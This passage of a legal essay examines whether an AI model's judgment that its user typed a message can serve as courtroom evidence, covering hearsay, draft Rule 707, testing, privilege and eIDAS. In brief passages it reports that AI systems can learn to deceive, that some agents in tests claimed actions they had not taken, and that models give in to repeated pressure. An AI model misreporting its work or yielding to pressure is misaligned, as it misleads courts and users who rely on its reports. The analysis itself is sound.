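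"I'm at home tonight" is different, because Ana asserted it. If she offers it to prove that she was at home, it is hearsay. An exception for descriptions of something as it happens might let it in, but it wouldn't cover "I was at home on Tuesday", typed on Friday. Roth distinguishes machines that make their own claims from those that only pass on what people have told them. If the assistant later turned Friday's message into a note that the user was at home on Tuesday, a judge should still treat the note as Ana's statement. Otherwise, anyone could avoid the hearsay rule by having a chatbot repeat what they said.

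Prosecutors might argue that Ana had a bot write the whole conversation. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a rule for such disputes, 901(c), which covers AI-generated text. Whoever alleges a fabrication would have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding the draft in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026), only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a deepfake challenge. The signed daily fingerprints described earlier would show that nobody had added Ana's message later, but they couldn't rule out that a bot sent it at 9.40.

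### The assistant's conclusion and Rule 707

If a forensic linguist testified that Ana wrote the message, Rule 702 would apply. Her lawyer would have to show that the testimony would probably help the jury, rested on sufficient facts, used reliable methods and applied them reliably. The linguist could not avoid these requirements by relying on the assistant's analysis.

The rules of evidence leave a gap when no expert testifies. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT concluded the defendant committed the crime (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). By the same reasoning, Ana's sister might be able to testify that the assistant told her it was Ana.

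The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version published in August 2025 applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same evidence from a witness would have counted as expert testimony. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft that covers only artificial intelligence.

1. The party offering the AI's output must establish that it will help the court or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and reflects a reliable application of them.
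2. That party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, the court may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.
3. The other side must get reasonable notice.
4. The rule does not apply to facts that a court can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them.

The published version drew more than 70 written comments, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage the practice. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

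The Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs (Williams, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, 2026). The American Bar Association also called the proposal redundant (LexVisio, *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) complained that any computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence. One witness searched for cases in which somebody offered a generative AI's conclusions without an expert and had found none as of January 2026 (U.S. Courts, 2026). That result doesn't contradict the rule's supporters, because the problem also includes older kinds of AI. The committee's example is a facial recognition result presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button".

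In May 2026, the committee decided not to move the rule forward until it had consulted technology experts at an October symposium. One purpose of the symposium, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, was to ask whether the rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even in May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date for any version to take effect more than three years away, so Ana's judge would have to rely on the existing rules.

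Rule 707 might not cover a vouch. It applies only where a human witness would have to be an expert, and people don't need expertise to recognise someone they know. Ana's sister may testify that a letter is in Ana's handwriting or that a voice on a recording is hers. A provider could argue that its assistant knows Ana in the same way, and Roth mentions that some machines, such as robot security guards, will offer the equivalent of ordinary testimony. But jurors know from experience how well sisters recognise each other, and they have no experience of how well a language model recognises its user from 200 words. A judge should therefore treat the assistant's conclusion as expert evidence, like a linguist's. If the committee revives the rule, it could say so in its explanatory note.

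### Roth's argument and the replies

Lawyers traditionally worry that a human witness may be insincere, unclear, forgetful or mistaken about what she saw. Roth argues that machines have comparable faults, which she calls black box dangers, and that courts are wrong to treat a machine's claim as a mere object, like a bloodstained knife. Jurors can examine a knife for themselves, but they have to decide whether to believe what a machine reports.

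A machine can be designed to give false results, as when Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions during tests. A system can also learn to deceive because deception helps it reach a goal. When an assistant vouches for its user, the most likely form of deception is a pass mark that the provider has deliberately set too low. In tests by He and colleagues, some agents also reported doing things they hadn't done.

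A machine's statement can also be unclear. Roth imagines an eyewitness who tells the police he is "damn sure" and means about 80%, while the jury assumes 99%. An assistant's statement that it is "highly confident" Ana typed a message creates the same problem, and so does "band B" unless somebody explains it to the jury.

Finally, a machine can analyse the facts badly because of a programming mistake, a poor assumption or unsuitable training data. Roth describes a New York murder case in which two programs analysed the same DNA data. TrueAllele found no statistical support for a match with the defendant, Oral Hillary, while STRmix reported a likelihood ratio of 300,000 in favour of one. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not done the validation studies the state required, and Hillary was acquitted. Two assistants with the same three years of messages could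 presumably reach different conclusions about Ana.

Roth wrote in 2017 that a machine doesn't suffer from memory loss. Today's assistants have something close to memory loss because they drop details and rewrite their notes, so comparing them to human witnesses is more accurate now than it was then.

She nevertheless rejects a general ban like the hearsay rule. That rule depends on the oath, physical confrontation and cross-examination, which don't suit machines, and courts turned to machines partly because human witnesses are fallible. She also thinks the hearsay rule already excludes too much useful evidence. She prefers to give jurors what they need to judge a machine, through design standards, access before trial, reliability checks, ways to challenge the machine in court, and sometimes required corroboration.

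One reply is that a machine's output is really its programmer's statement, so the programmer should testify. Roth answers that a programmer who never saw the event can't confirm or deny what the machine reported. This applies to Ana's assistant, whose developers have never heard of her.

Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Many would still be admitted under the hearsay rule's exceptions, which he thinks would sort good AI evidence from bad surprisingly well. His approach has one clear attraction for vouches, which is that courts admit routine business records more readily than documents prepared for a lawsuit. A judge might therefore admit a vouch that the provider issued to the bank that evening and exclude a conclusion that the assistant reached for Ana's lawyer a year later. But the committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't fit, because the remedy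 for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

*Why Black Box AI Evidence Should Not Be Allowed in Criminal Cases* (Meltzer, 2024) argues for excluding such evidence from criminal trials altogether. When prosecutors offer an assistant's vouch against a defendant, unexplainable software seems a poor basis for prison, and excluding the vouch loses little if the stored messages are available. The rule is harder to defend when an innocent defendant has no other evidence, so a court could reasonably be stricter about vouches offered by the prosecution than about those offered by the defense.

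### Replacing the oath and cross-examination

A human witness swears an oath, which is meant to appeal to her conscience and makes deliberate lying a crime punishable by prison. She also answers the other side's questions. An assistant can produce the words of an oath, but they don't change how it works or expose it to punishment. The threat of punishment has to fall on a person, such as an employee of the provider. She could declare, under penalty of perjury, which checks the system ran, on which session and with what result, but she couldn't honestly swear that Ana typed the message.

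Cross-examination tests whether a witness saw clearly, remembers correctly, means what she says and has a reason to lie. Unlike a breath-testing machine, an assistant will answer if a lawyer asks how it knows that a message came from Ana. But its explanation may be a plausible account composed on the spot, with little connection to what produced its verdict. Pressing the assistant is also a bad test, because models sometimes give in to repetition, so a changed answer may reflect only the lawyer's persistence.

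Testing the system is a better substitute. Roth wants the opposing side to have access before trial so it can change the inputs and see how the results change, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical cases to an expert. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* proposes a framework for defence lawyers to test such programs on the cases most relevant to their own. In Ana's trial, the prosecution could have her partner write twenty recipe requests and count how many the assistant attributes to Ana.

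Access to the code can matter too. Roth reports that an expert who reviewed the software of a breath-testing machine used in New Jersey found 19,500 errors, nine of which he thought could affect a reading. The court still admitted the results but required changes to the program. Reading a language model's code would reveal much less, because most of what determines an answer is in the model's weights.

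Repeat runs show whether an answer is stable. If the assistant attributes the message to Ana in 90 of 100 runs, that doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that she typed it, since a mistake in the notes could skew every run in the same way. But seeing all the runs does help a court tell when one side has presented a rare answer as typical. If each run has a 10% chance of producing "not Ana", a prosecutor who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting that answer at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). Both sides should therefore have to disclose every run.

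Published error rates help only if they cover the people who could plausibly have been using the assistant in the user's place. Roth warns that developers often validate software under ideal conditions, while courts use it in difficult cases. A provider might truthfully report that few strangers pass its test, but the jury needs to know how often Ana's partner would pass, because no stranger had a reason to be in her kitchen asking about recipes.

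All these tests require the system as it was that evening. By the time of the trial, the provider may have replaced the model twice, and the assistant may have rewritten its notes about Ana. Testing a new model doesn't repeat the original test, even if the two models agree, and an answer of "not Ana" doesn't show that the old model was wrong. The provider would have to preserve the model, its instructions, the search software and the relevant memories, and run the tests on a sealed copy so that the lawyers' questions don't become new memories. One archived copy of each model would serve every user. The draft note to the revised Rule 707 would have judges ask what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A provider that can't preserve and test its system this way should expect a court to give its assistant's conclusion very little weight.

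New answers from the assistant are the weakest evidence that Ana's lawyer could offer. If the assistant reports that she never mentioned a transfer, the lawyer can search the messages and show the jury the result. Anything the answer adds to those messages is the model's inference, made for the trial from notes that may have changed, so the sensible use of new questions is to find relevant messages. Questions about Ana's honesty would raise a separate problem. After three years of confidences, the assistant could say a lot about it, but prosecutors generally may not use a defendant's character to prove that she acted in line with it on a particular occasion.

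### An alibi that can be turned around

Records from personal devices have already contradicted their users. Roth mentions a case in which Fitbit data undermined a woman's claim that she had been asleep when somebody attacked her. She distinguishes a Fitbit, which interprets the body's signals, from an Amazon Echo, which simply records voices. In an Arkansas murder case, Amazon resisted a demand for an Echo's recordings until the defendant agreed to release them. Prosecutors later dropped the charge.

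Chat records are now used in a similar way. In October 2025, federal prosecutors cited ChatGPT records in their complaint against a man accused of starting the fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. In March 2026, a Delaware judge ruled against the games publisher Krafton in a case where the evidence included its chief executive's ChatGPT conversations about avoiding a payment of up to $250 million. The records were used to show what people had typed, and neither case tested an assistant's opinion about who was typing.

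The hearsay rule treats the two sides differently. Ana needs an exception to offer her message "I'm at home tonight" as proof that she was at home. Prosecutors can use her message "I moved the money myself" without one, because a party's own statements are admissible against her. This makes some sense, since Ana had a reason to create a false alibi but hardly any reason to invent a confession.

It also exposes a weakness in earlier tests of vouching, which assume that an impostor is working against the user. A user who wants a false alibi can help the impostor. She could give her partner her password, the quiz answers and a message to copy out at 9.40, or schedule a program to send the message. Against a willing accomplice, the likelihood ratio of a pass may be close to 1, however well the assistant detects impostors who are working against Ana. Her lawyer would do better to look for evidence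 that is harder to arrange, such as testimony from a neighbour who saw her in the kitchen.

Ana also can't offer only the part that helps her. If she relies on the assistant's conclusion, prosecutors will reasonably ask for the material behind it, and the safeguards Roth recommends strengthen that request. Testing the conclusion properly could mean opening three years of messages about her father's illness and her finances. A judge could limit the loss of privacy by having a neutral expert run the tests and disclose only the messages that bear on the case. Even so, a lawyer should read the whole log before offering any of it as evidence.

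Privilege gives her little protection. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a former executive charged with fraud had used Claude to work through his defence and later shared the results with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that the prosecution could use the records because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy undermined any claim of confidentiality, and the executive's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. The result might have been different if they had.

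Other rulings have protected work done for a lawsuit. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California shielded prompts that lawyers had written while preparing their case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a Michigan magistrate judge refused to make a plaintiff without a lawyer hand over her AI material, reasoning that putting information into a program was not the same as giving it to an opponent. These decisions don't bind other courts, and *Warner* is hard to reconcile with *Heppner* on whether using a chatbot gives up protection. Neither *Tremblay* nor *Warner* would protect most of Ana's memory store, because she wasn't preparing for a trial when she asked about the recipe. American law lets a wife refuse to testify against her husband in a federal criminal case, but it has no equivalent for an assistant, even if its user has told it more than she has told her husband.

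### What European law would recognise

The EU's eIDAS regulation covers electronic attestations of attributes, which are signed statements about a person's characteristics, rights or permissions. A court may not refuse one as evidence merely because it is electronic or because its issuer lacks official status. An attestation has the same legal effect as a lawfully issued paper one if it comes from a qualified provider, which a national authority has approved and independent auditors check at least every two years.

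A university's electronic diploma can replace the paper one because the university decides who has a degree. An AI company has no authority to decide who typed a message, so its attestation would be worth about as much as a letter giving its opinion, and the judge would still have to decide whether that opinion was right.

An assistant's provider could apply for qualified status, but a memory-based vouch would be hard to fit into the scheme. Before issuing a qualified attestation, a provider has to verify the person's identity through an official electronic ID, a meeting in person or another method that auditors have confirmed gives high confidence. A quiz about a flat falls far short of that standard. The regulation also forbids issuers to combine personal data from their attestation service with personal data from their other services, and a vouch depends on using Ana's conversations with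 the assistant for attestation. Her consent might not solve this, because the ban has no obvious exception for it.

"This account has existed since March 2023" and "this person showed us her passport" are more promising statements. The strongest European tool for Ana's log is a qualified electronic time stamp. Courts presume that the stamp gives the correct date and time and that nobody has changed the data since. If the provider had an independent qualified company stamp the log's daily fingerprints, anyone who disputed the log's dates would have to disprove them.

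### Who answers for the statement

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. Vouching might be an example of what he meant. If a court accepted the assistant as a witness in its own right and it was wrong about Ana, the provider could blame the assistant, which nobody can punish.

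Roth's proposals don't require legal personhood. She treats the machine as the source of a claim so that lawyers can test the claim, and she accepts that the machine's programmers may still be legally responsible for the output. She would apply the constitutional right to confront witnesses to some machines, partly because prosecutors could otherwise use software to avoid responsibility for an accusation. Bellin would put AI statements under a rule written for people, but mainly to restrict the use of those statements. The Pope's objection is strong against letting an assistant take an oath, but much weaker against examining its output as carefully as a person's.

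Instead, a named company could make the statement and a named employee could sign it. In Ana's case, it might read: "At 9.40 p.m. our system received this message in a session opened with her security key. Version 12 of our authorship test gave it a score that 70% of genuine users and 30% of their partners reach." The figures are invented, but a court could check every part of such a statement, and the company could be liable if any part were false. The jury would also see how little the score adds, since it is only 2.3 times as likely if Ana wrote the message as if her partner did.

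But a signature can become a formality. Roth describes experts who read out a machine's results and give the jury the impression that somebody has examined them. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not introduce one analyst's signed laboratory report through a colleague who had neither done nor observed the test. No analyst watches Ana type, so the person who signs a vouch should be someone who knows how the test was built and where it fails, and who will come to court to answer questions about it. If the provider can't find an employee willing to do that, the court should use only the log.
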